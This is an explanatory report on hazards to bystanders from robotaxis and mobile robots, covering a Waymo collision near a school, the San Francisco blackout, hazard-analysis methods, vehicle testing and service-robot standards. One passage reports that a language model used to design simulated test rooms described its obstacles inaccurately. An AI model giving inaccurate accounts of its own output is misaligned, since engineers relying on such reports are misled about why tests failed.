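| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The first row supports Waymo's case, because at 25 mph, the speed limit there, neither driver could have done much. The car's approach speed of 17 mph probably protected the girl more than its fast reactions did. The lower rows support Waymo's critics, because a human driver who expected children and slowed to 13 mph would not have hit her, despite reacting more slowly than the computer. The Waymo needed only about another half metre to stop, so at 15 mph it would have stopped in time.

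The 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, but children are no more careful beyond that legal boundary. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in these surroundings and kept to the posted limits.

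In its defence, Waymo says the girl "suddenly entered the roadway", according to School Bus Fleet. She did, but a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event outside a school at half past eight. Waymo may well be right that its car reacted better than a human would have from 17 mph, but that is a narrower question than NHTSA's, because a careful driver might have been going slower. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

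### Why children are the hardest test

Waymo could brief a remote assistant and at least show a passenger some instructions, but it cannot train the children in every city where it drives. A six-year-old getting off a bus would meet none of the conditions that the European drone rules set for an involved person.

Parents and schools give children some training, part of which teaches them to trust a school bus's red lights and stop arm. These signals make drivers responsible for stopping, so that a child does not have to judge the speed of a car. A child who has learned to rely on them may be in more danger from a car that fails to stop than a child who trusts no traffic. The pilots in Moscow similarly relied on thrust reversers that did not deploy.

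A car that stops and then drives on may be especially confusing. In Austin, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and a child at the kerb could reasonably have taken that to mean it was safe to cross. An adult might check the driver's face first, but there was nobody in the car.

Other children ignore the rules, like the girl in Santa Monica who crossed away from the junction. Children are also easier to injure than adults, and short enough for a parked car to hide them. An assessor therefore has to plan for children who run out where there is no signal, as well as those who trust the signal.

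A car that reacts in half a second and brakes as hard as in the earlier calculation can stop within six metres from just under 15 mph. If a child appears four metres ahead, the car must be doing no more than 11 mph to stop in time, and at two metres less than 7 mph. Lower speed therefore helps, but beside a queue of parents' cars even a very cautious speed cannot rule out a collision. Keeping empty cars off the street while children are arriving would remove that hazard without relying on anything the children had learned.

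## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and by evening Waymo robotaxis were stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city, some in the way of fire crews and an ambulance. Many had stopped to send a query to a person, as Waymo had designed them to do, but the queries came in faster than people could answer them.

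The jam in San Francisco was a case of emergent behaviour at the level of a fleet, because it required hundreds of cars to send requests for help within the same few hours. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, by contrast, could occur with just one car and one bus.

### How the cars treated dark traffic lights

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers all stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until somebody answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

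The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to its depots because the power had failed at its own facilities too. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above the usual volume, and responses slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

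Waymo has not explained why the surge came at 5 p.m. The sun had just set and the streets were congested, and either could have made junctions harder for the cars to interpret, but that is a guess. The bunching of requests is easier to explain, because a power cut presents the same problem to every car in the district at once, and cars running the same software tend to need help in the same situations.

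Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen had described this risk more than a year earlier in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They list a large power cut affecting traffic signals, overloaded mobile networks and a botched software update as events that could disable hundreds of automated cars at once. Safety forecasts that treat each car's failures as independent would miss all three.

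Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. Some accounts mistakenly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo cautions that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but the minority of crossings that went badly were enough to overwhelm the people answering requests for help.

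### A queue model

All the numbers in this model are invented. A fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote helpers. Each helper takes one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. A car that sends a request stands still until a helper answers.

On an ordinary day, each of the 800 cars requests help once every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, which keeps the helpers busy a third of the time. During a power cut, each moving car requests help five times an hour. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, but the helpers can answer only 1,200. Cars therefore join the queue faster than they leave it, until only 240 are still moving and the other 560 are stopped. At that point, new requests arrive as fast as the helpers can answer them (240 × 5 = 1,200).

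| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Average standstill per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 793 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 240 | 560 | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 120 | 680 | 34 minutes |

The request rate has very little effect until it reaches about 1.5 an hour, after which the fleet quickly comes to a standstill. If the rate jumps to five an hour while every car is moving, about 350 are standing still after 12 minutes and more than 500 after half an hour, so a manager who waited an hour to be sure of the trend would act too late.

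Every car follows the same cautious rule in every row of the table, and testing one car would not reveal the problem. A lone car in a blackout asks for help about five times an hour, waits a minute each time and spends 12 minutes out of every 13 moving. A tester would probably approve of its caution. At that rate, 20 helpers can support about 260 cars, so a trial with 200 cars, which would send about 920 requests an hour, would also go well. Above 260, each extra car adds one to the number standing still without increasing the number moving.

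Hiring more helpers would clear the queue, but it would take just over 60, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. With 40, 320 cars would still be stationary. The model's ratio of one helper for every 40 cars is invented, but it may be close to the real one. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. Waymo has not published how many of them were on duty for San Francisco that evening.

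In the model, every answer frees a car, which is optimistic. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Telling the second car in a line that it may proceed does not help while the first is still waiting, so helpers may need to answer particular cars first. Smith suspects that the industry is bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of staff would cause. He wrote most of this before Waymo gave its explanation, and nobody outside the company can check whether his suspicion applies to that evening.

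Suspending the service doesn't empty the queue either, because a car returning to the depot still has to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, and may have to send a request at each one. This may partly explain why reports of obstructive cars in San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

### The honking car park

Waymo had already had a harmless version of the same problem. In the summer of 2024, its cars kept people awake near a San Francisco car park by honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had recently taught the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, to prevent low-speed collisions. This was useful and fairly rare on the street, but in the car park dozens of robotaxis were backing in and out of spaces next to one another, and each set off the others' horns. Waymo admitted that it had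 not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and changed the software.

As with the dark traffic lights, the rule was reasonable, and testing one car alone would not have revealed the problem. But the honking happened night after night and the neighbours complained, so Waymo found out with little harm done. The queue for remote assistance became obvious only when a large power cut led many cars to request help at once.

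### Whom the stationary cars held up

Some robotaxis stopped at the dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of the junction, where drivers had to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025). One rideshare driver told state regulators that he had sat in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with "no driver, no quick response", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Drivers can wave or sound the horn at a hesitant person, but a car waiting for a message from its operator will not respond to such signals.

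A pedestrian at an unlit junction cannot easily tell whether a stationary robotaxi is giving way or waiting for remote approval to cross. If it is waiting for approval, it may set off when a helper, possibly in the Philippines, gives it, and the pedestrian has no way to know when that will happen. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts on if the car cannot proceed, but lets them get out if they choose. That evening, getting out could have meant stepping into a dark junction.

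The fullest record of what happened to the emergency services is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the state on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. It counts 42 separate reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them concerned Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. In three cases, fire department records show Waymo cars interfering with an emergency response:

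- At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire in Chinatown, the first crew arrived at 5:36 p.m., within four minutes of the dispatch, but a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue held up a second one. A dispatcher who rang the company was still on hold at 5:53.

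At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue. She answered his first messages with a thumbs-up, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Mass Transit. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before seven and that somebody should have told him.

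The first of the three cases happened well before the surge in requests, so the queue probably did not cause it. The city also admits it cannot cleanly separate the trouble the cars caused from what the power cut would have caused anyway. It believes its figures are too low, because its staff were answering emergencies and had little time to write reports about robotaxis.

Waymo's account is milder. In January its representative told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to give the number of stalled cars, saying it was a trade secret. The company released the figures three weeks later. It knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move by hand, whereas the city documented at least four such incidents. Waymo told the state that the event had raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules. At a city hearing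 in March, however, its programme manager for incident response accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps".

### Emergency crews as partly trained bystanders

Firefighters, police officers and paramedics fall between involved persons and untrained bystanders, because they take no part in running a robotaxi but many have had some training. Waymo reported in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 of them in the United States and elsewhere.

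Under the San Francisco fire department's procedure, a trained firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they can release it so that the firefighter can drive it out of the way. A crew that has practised this should lose less time than one dealing with an empty car for the first time.

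Training cannot reach everybody who may need it. A large fire can bring in crews from towns where no robotaxi has ever driven, and new recruits join every year. Bus and tow-truck drivers also have to deal with stalled cars. San Francisco expects several more companies to run driverless cars, and a crew trained on one company's controls may not know another's.

Most of the procedure depends on someone at Waymo answering the phone, which is a more serious limit. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The power cut therefore weakened the main safeguard against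 stranded cars, and a perfectly trained crew could still have been stuck on Grant Avenue.

Crews are also busiest when they are most likely to need this training. Emergency calls in San Francisco were about 40% above average that day, and calls to the fire department were 58% above average. Moving a robotaxi takes a firefighter away from those calls, which is why city officials complained of becoming "default roadside assistance". A firefighter this busy would count as uninvolved under EASA's test for drones, no matter how well briefed they were.

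The city had seen such problems before. By August 2023, its fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without effect, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

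### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Its director of product management told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark lights also triggers an internal alert. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, but it did not tell the hearing how many staff it had added.

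In the queue model, the first change moves the fleet from five requests an hour back towards the top of the table, which would help far more than doubling the number of helpers. But the car loses a second opinion in situations where its software used to request one. In the school-bus and Cruise cases, moving when the car should have waited was much worse than waiting when it could have moved. That is still true of a single car at a dark junction, but when hundreds of cars wait at once and ambulances cannot get past, the harm from waiting can outweigh the risk that the confirmation was there to prevent. Waymo has not published how often its cars now cross a dark junction when they should have waited.

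The blackout message also has to reach the cars. Smith points out that if a power cut took down all wireless communication, no robotaxi could get remote assistance, and a warning from headquarters would not get through either. Koopman considers an earthquake the real test. A car that could at least get out of traffic without remote assistance would be much safer in an earthquake. Smith has argued for years that industry definitions should set a minimum standard for where a car may stop.

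### What the regulators changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some of them carry out a 2024 law that predates the power cut. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, give the crews access to manual controls, and report when their vehicles become immobilised. Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

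The two-minute rule is probably the most useful of these. On 20 December, the city twice told companies to avoid the area around the Chinatown fire, and a Waymo still blocked Grant Avenue. But the rule will be hard to meet if cars have to ask for help before they move. In the queue model, a car that needed an answer would still be stopped 28 minutes later. The 30-second rule has a similar weakness, because a person can answer the telephone promptly and still be unable to move the car.

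The state has since passed a law that lets local authorities penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The maximum penalty is $10,000 and the law takes effect in 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay might have qualified, but the threshold excludes some serious delays, such as holding up a fire engine for 25 minutes.

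These rules mostly deal with a car that is already in the way. San Francisco also wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises to test them. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue model supports tying requirements to fleet size, because in the model a fleet of 200 cars copes with the blackout and a fleet of 800 with the same software and helpers does not.

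The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, but it may not learn that a fleet is too large until the cars are already blocking the streets. A company could find out sooner by simulating a power cut with as many cars and helpers as it has, and repeating the simulation whenever it adds cars.

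## Searching for hazards that the robot's task description leaves out

A company can simulate a power cut only if it has thought of that hazard. Engineers often begin a hazard analysis with a description of the machine's job, which may leave out the thing that later hurts somebody. A team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem in 2011 while analysing a robot waiter, and devised a method that begins with the robot's surroundings instead. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes the problem, the method and three small trials.

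### What the waiter's task list missed

The robot waiter existed only as a design. It would wait in a café until a customer called it, take the order, fetch the drink from the bar with its one arm and deliver it. The team broke this job into tasks such as "pick up drink" and worked through some of them in six sessions between April and June 2011.

They used six guide words from SHARD, a method developed at the University of York for analysing computer systems. Analysts apply each guide word to each task as a prompt for imagining how it could go wrong. "Omission" means the robot fails to do the task, and "commission" means it does the task when it should not. "Early" and "late" concern timing. "Coarse" means a value is plainly wrong, and "subtle" means it looks valid but is wrong.

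The guide-word analysis produced some useful requirements. For instance, the arm might drive into the bar table, so it needs a proximity sensor. The gripper might also hold a cup too weakly and drop it. But the discussion kept drifting away from the guide words. If a fault sent the robot across the room too fast, the team couldn't judge the severity without knowing what it would hit. A chair would fall over, but a child could be badly hurt. No guide word prompted the team to ask who else might be in the café, and the only things outside the robot they had recorded were those the job required.

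Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in earlier work, where engineers analysed a walking aid that crosses a room by itself to reach its user but recorded no hazards from unrelated things in its way. They warn that a neat set of guide words can mislead manufacturers into thinking an assessment is complete.

They call the robot's job its mission. Non-mission tasks are the other things it must do to stay operational and avoid causing harm, such as keeping clear of a dog or a wet floor. They suggest these tasks may make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot has to handle. This is an impression from their sessions and not a count, but it is plausible for any machine that moves among the public.

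They also use the distinction to separate automatic from autonomous machines. An automatic machine performs only its mission, because people either keep everything else out of its way or stay on hand to deal with it. Driverless railways are one of their examples, although McDermid and his co-authors count the Docklands Light Railway as autonomous.

### The environmental survey

The Bristol method is called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis. Before the conventional analysis, the team lists under three headings what the robot could encounter. The examples here come from a trial on a guide robot for a care home.

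| Heading | Guide words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Lifts, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, fire sprinklers |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, line, surface or volume; volumes may be fixed, movable or moving | Lamps, cables, spilt beads, wheelchairs |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robots, guide dogs, visitors, children |

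No list of named objects can be complete, because somebody can always bring in a new one. The headings sort objects by shape and by whether they move with a purpose, so that any new object can fit under one of them, even if it is not among the examples.

For each item, the analysts record how the robot would normally deal with it, how that could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. In the care-home trial, a wheeled robot that failed to detect a staircase could fall and hit its user. The suggested measures included a sensor pointing at the floor, a baby gate at the top of the stairs and training users to remember that the robot cannot climb. Training is the weakest of these, particularly in a home where some residents may forget it.

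### What the trials found

All three trials used designs or early specifications, not working robots. In September 2011, four people spent less than two hours surveying the robot waiter's café. In the published extracts, the earlier analysis covers the risk that the robot might spill a drink. The survey also covers the risk that the robot might drive over liquid or broken glass, slip and fall. The group added that slipping could make the robot lose track of its position, and that a doorstep might topple it onto people.

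A second group at the same workshop surveyed hazards for a search-and-rescue robot. They listed burning rooms and the edges of vertical drops, and proposed putting hooks on the robot's back to catch an edge if the robot fell. The method was hard to apply because none of the researchers knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the list.

The trial on the care-home robot was the most extensive, though still partial. A master's student did most of it in 2012 by brainstorming, without surveying a care home. The resulting list covered people standing, sitting and lying down, and children who might play with the robot.

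Participants at the workshop said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. However, they needed the authors' help to finish, and the waiter group ignored one column of the worksheet. The trials give good reason to think that the survey prompts different questions from SHARD, but they did not measure how many hazards it misses. To find out, separate teams would have to apply each method to the same robot, and someone would have to compare their lists with what went wrong in use. Dogramadzi and colleagues planned a full analysis of one application as the next test of their claim.

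### STPA and the child in the corridor

They also thought that an approach based on Leveson's work might find non-mission interactions. Its hazard analysis method is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Leveson and Thomas explain in their handbook. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a model of the whole system, showing which people and programs control what, and what feedback each receives.

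For each command in the model, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or end too soon. The analysts then ask why this might happen. Often the reason is that the controller's understanding of the situation is wrong.

In this invented example, a robot carries post along an office corridor. It stops when its laser scanner, 20 cm above the floor, detects anything less than a metre ahead. If something blocks it for 30 seconds, it waits for the receptionist, who can look through its forward camera and press "resume". One day an employee brings in his four-year-old daughter.

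| Prompt | What could happen | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: human | The girl lies down to look under the robot, below the scanner's beam, and it runs over her hand | A second sensor near the floor |
| Survey: moving object | She chases a ball into the side of the robot | Lower speed, soft edges |
| STPA: "stop" not given | The scanner detects nothing, so the robot drives on | A second sensor near the floor |
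| STPA: "resume" given when unsafe | The receptionist sees an empty corridor while the girl is lying just below the camera's view | A camera view of the floor |
| STPA: "move" given too early | The girl steps aside and the robot sets off while her foot is still beside a wheel | A short delay before moving |
| STPA: "reverse" lasts too long | The robot backs away from her into somebody behind it | A rear sensor |

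The survey quickly leads analysts to the girl on the floor, because it has a heading for humans and they can ask what positions people take. With STPA, they find the same gap only if somebody asks what might be below the beam. STPA is much better for finding the receptionist's mistake, because its model includes her as a controller, while the survey would treat her as another person the robot might bump into. Her role resembles that of the remote assistant in Austin whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus.

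The two methods therefore work well together, since the survey supplies situations in which the analysts can examine each command. This can become laborious, because 30 situations, four commands and four ways for each command to be unsafe make 480 combinations, most of which will be harmless.

### A comparison using a drone swarm

Some hazards come from many machines or people acting at once. When the Millennium Footbridge opened in London, pedestrians produced sideways forces that its engineers had not anticipated, and the bridge had to close. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, use this case as an example of emergence that is bad for safety. They ask whether existing methods can identify such risks, including those an attacker causes deliberately.

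They compare four methods that cover both accidents and attacks:

- STPA-SafeSec is a version of STPA that adds security.
- FMVEA lists how each component could fail or be attacked.
- Bayesian networks calculate the probabilities of linked events.
- Aven's unified framework combines diagrams of causes and consequences with an analysis of uncertainty.

They consider an imaginary swarm of drones that receives false sensor data. They rate each method on seven factors that can contribute to emergent risks.

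| Factor | Methods that address it |
|---|---|
| Scientific unknowns | Bayesian networks and the unified framework |
| Loss of safety margins as parts become tightly linked | STPA-SafeSec |
| Feedback that amplifies a disturbance | STPA-SafeSec |
| Changes over time | STPA-SafeSec |
| Communication | The unified framework; the others partly |
| Information that some parts of the system lack | Bayesian networks and the unified framework, partly |
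| Malicious acts | All four, partly |

No method does well in every respect, so Kaloudi and Li suggest combining them and perhaps developing a new one. They credit only STPA-SafeSec with handling interactions between components, but they criticize it for not considering parts that might hide information, such as control software based on neural networks, which is a serious gap for robots whose software learns.

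Kaloudi and Li based these ratings on their reading of other people's work and did not run the four methods on a swarm. Some ratings are debatable. For example, they mark down Bayesian networks for not identifying how likely components are to depend on one another, although representing dependencies is the main purpose of such networks. They also limit the exercise to simpler kinds of emergence, which analysts can in principle predict. The table is a reasonable guide to what each method is designed to look for, but it contains no evidence about how many hazards each would find.

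### A driving test for unknown dangers

Testing can expose hazards that nobody wrote down, because the machine may fail in ways the tester did not expect. The car standard ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Once a test reveals an unknown, unsafe situation, engineers can try to fix it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how a car's software works. Their Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. It covers skills such as avoiding a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, each under varied conditions. For a cut-in, the testers vary the other car's distance and relative speed. They leave out cases that are trivially easy or physically impossible to survive,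 and spread the tests over the rest. The car must avoid a collision in every test.

A car that passes receives a certificate with a stated level of confidence, which depends on the assumption that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. Liu and colleagues, in their cut-in example, set the chance of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero, so the confidence comes from the assumption and not from the results. Learned software may not be so consistent across similar cases. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg within about a second, while she kept walking.

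The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, is meant to expose "unknown unsafe" events by putting the software into simulated traffic and measuring how often it crashes. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that measuring their rate directly could take billions of miles. The simulator therefore looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, and then corrects the measured crash rate for this change.

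Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 5% of them (invented figures). The true rate is then five crashes per million encounters. If the simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 1,000 encounters will produce about 500 cut-ins and 25 crashes. Each crash is then weighted by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, because cut-ins are 5,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road.

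25 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000005, or five crashes per million encounters

The tester gets the right crash rate for the simulated traffic from 1,000 encounters instead of millions, but that rate may not match real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on real roads as in the simulator, the true crash rate from them is ten times as high as the estimate. If the simulator gives an event a probability of zero, it will never occur in the test, however many encounters the tester runs.

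To make the traffic realistic, Liu and colleagues base the other drivers' behaviour on recordings of real driving. To produce mistakes, they make each simulated vehicle occasionally ignore one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They then adjust the frequency of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. This is a sensible way to imitate a driver who fails to look, but a child who runs after a ball makes a different kind of mistake.

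The simulator selects dangerous manoeuvres by estimating their danger with a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. A situation that would confuse the software but not a person may therefore get little extra testing. The main measure is crashes, so a car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anybody would not be penalised. The calculation also places only one automated car among other traffic, so it would not reproduce the queue for remote assistance in San Francisco.

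Part I presents the method without test results, and Part II applies it to an open-source driving system in simulation and in a field test. A stronger check would be to test a car before wide deployment, then compare the predicted crash rate and types of failure with its record on the road.

### Language models that invent difficult rooms

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to write the test situations. They define an edge case as a rare situation at the boundary of the conditions the machine was designed for. They present the method as a complement to STPA, which can generate many scenarios but only a few edge cases.

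The system runs on one laptop. One language model reads a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements, and writes four scenarios at a time. A different model criticises them, and the first revises them. The robot then attempts each revised scenario 50 times in a simulator. If the robot succeeds in 45 or fewer attempts, collides more than 24 times or reaches too few of its targets, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, that model writes different ones.

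The robot under test has to visit numbered tiles in the right order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. Hodge and colleagues trained it on 15 million randomly generated layouts. They then compared their method with two random generators, one of which placed at least five obstacles in each room. Each approach produced 512 scenarios and 25,600 attempts.

The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of attempts in the two sets of random rooms, and in a smaller share in the rooms that the language models designed. It generally scored higher in the language models' rooms, but a few of those rooms produced extremely bad results. This makes the set useful for finding weaknesses, but it would give a poor estimate of everyday performance.

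One of the three worst rooms had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In 50 attempts, the robot collided 89 times, ran out of time 15 times and visited a wrong tile seven times. Yet according to the language model's description of the room, the obstacles near the start had been reduced to improve reliability. Engineers who use such descriptions to explain a failure should therefore check them against the layout and the recorded run.

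Random placement is fairly easy to beat, and the comparison did not include other search methods, such as the evolutionary algorithms that the paper discusses. The language models also needed close supervision. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the robot from the instructions, the model put obstacles on the robot's starting point. Small models also tended to repeat themselves, so the system had to feed recent scenarios back to them.

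The experiment's most important limitation for bystanders is that the room contained only stationary obstacles and no people. The experiment shows that language models can find awkward arrangements of objects that random placement rarely produces. It does not show whether they can invent realistic examples of awkward human behaviour, such as a bystander approaching the robot out of curiosity or running away from it, and this would be harder to test.

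### Why a search cannot prove that nothing is left

Adelard's template requires the safety requirements to be complete. A structured search supports a claim of completeness better than an unstructured discussion does, because it makes a team look in places it might have skipped and leaves a record that a reviewer can challenge. For example, a care-home manager could read the survey and point out that residents hang coats on stationary objects, which could include the robot.

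The earlier cases show roughly what such methods could have caught, although hindsight makes the methods look more effective. A prompt about people lying down could have led Cruise's engineers to ask about a person under the car. With STPA, Waymo's engineers would have had to ask when "drive on" is unsafe beside a stopped school bus, and ask again after each software release. The queue in San Francisco is harder to find with these methods. STPA would raise the possibility that help arrives too late, but in an analysis of a single car that looks like a short wait.

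Methods that consider one thing at a time generally have trouble with combinations. A list of 60 items contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, which is too many to discuss in full. Yet the blockage in the invented hospital example happened only because several robots, a hospital bed and a broken lift were involved together.

Engineers can estimate how many hazards a search has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 60 hazards, of which the teams have found 50. But this assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams use the same guide words and neither thinks about anything below knee height, the estimate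 leaves out the hazards there too.

Tests have the same limitation. Even if 25,600 simulated attempts produced no new kind of failure, they would provide no evidence about what happens when a child is in the room.

Simulated bystanders do not solve this, because somebody has to decide how they behave. Recordings of ordinary traffic mostly show people responding to human drivers, and they may react differently to an empty car. In the cut-in test of Liu and colleagues, the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react, which makes the test easier to repeat on a track. A real driver might brake, sound the horn or have a change of mind. Observing people around the actual machine, as in the hospital example, can correct some of these assumptions, but only for the people who happen to pass during the trial.

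Dogramadzi and colleagues aim for the more modest standard of showing objectively that the designers have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards. They think their survey can support this claim for simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places. For more sophisticated robots, they expect the number of interactions to grow until designers can no longer make the claim credibly. They suggest that such robots should recognise unfamiliar things themselves and work out how to deal with them safely. That could help with objects nobody listed, but engineers would also have to assure another learned behaviour.

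A simpler precaution is to make the robot light, slow and soft-edged, which limits the harm whatever the cause. The next section covers the injury tests used to determine how light and slow it has to be.

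## Delivery, service and humanoid robots among the public

A robot's safe weight and speed depend on whom it might hit. ISO 13482:2014, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers machines that carry goods or people, give directions or patrol for security. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Pericle Salvini and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) argue that the standard cannot guarantee safety in public places because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

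In their view, the standard rests on an unstated assumption that public places have the same hazards as homes and offices. They name three differences: crowds, social norms (including the distance strangers keep from one another) and misbehaviour. For example, a robot that stops whenever something is in its way is usually safe in an office corridor. But in a crowd leaving a train, the person behind may fall over it, and teenagers who learn it always stops can trap it for fun.

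*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes an imaginary accident in an airport. A humanoid robot carrying luggage behind its owner's semi-autonomous wheelchair touches somebody's shoulder to ask for room. The person turns abruptly and knocks the robot off balance, so it throws its arms forward to recover. One arm hits a passer-by and bounces off harmlessly, because the designers made it yield on contact. But the recoil sends the robot crashing towards the wheelchair, which jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly bystander's foot. Each response is sensible on its own, but together they injure somebody who had nothing to do with either machine.

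A revised edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It covers commercial robots as well as personal ones, and bases its requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. Limits on contact could protect a pedestrian as well as a user, but ISO's summary mentions neither pedestrians nor bystanders. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition did not adequately cover the hazards of particular types of robot because few service robots were in use when it came out. Requirements written specifically for delivery robots would be a natural place to deal with pedestrians.

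Delivery robots usually need to cross roads. However, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, the 2024 draft contained no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic.

### Crash tests with an adult and a child

Engineers know a good deal about injuries from cars and factory robot arms, but service robots are much slower than cars and much heavier than most of the robot arms in earlier tests. According to Salvini and colleagues, service robots weigh 20 to 250 kg and usually have a top speed of about 2 metres a second.

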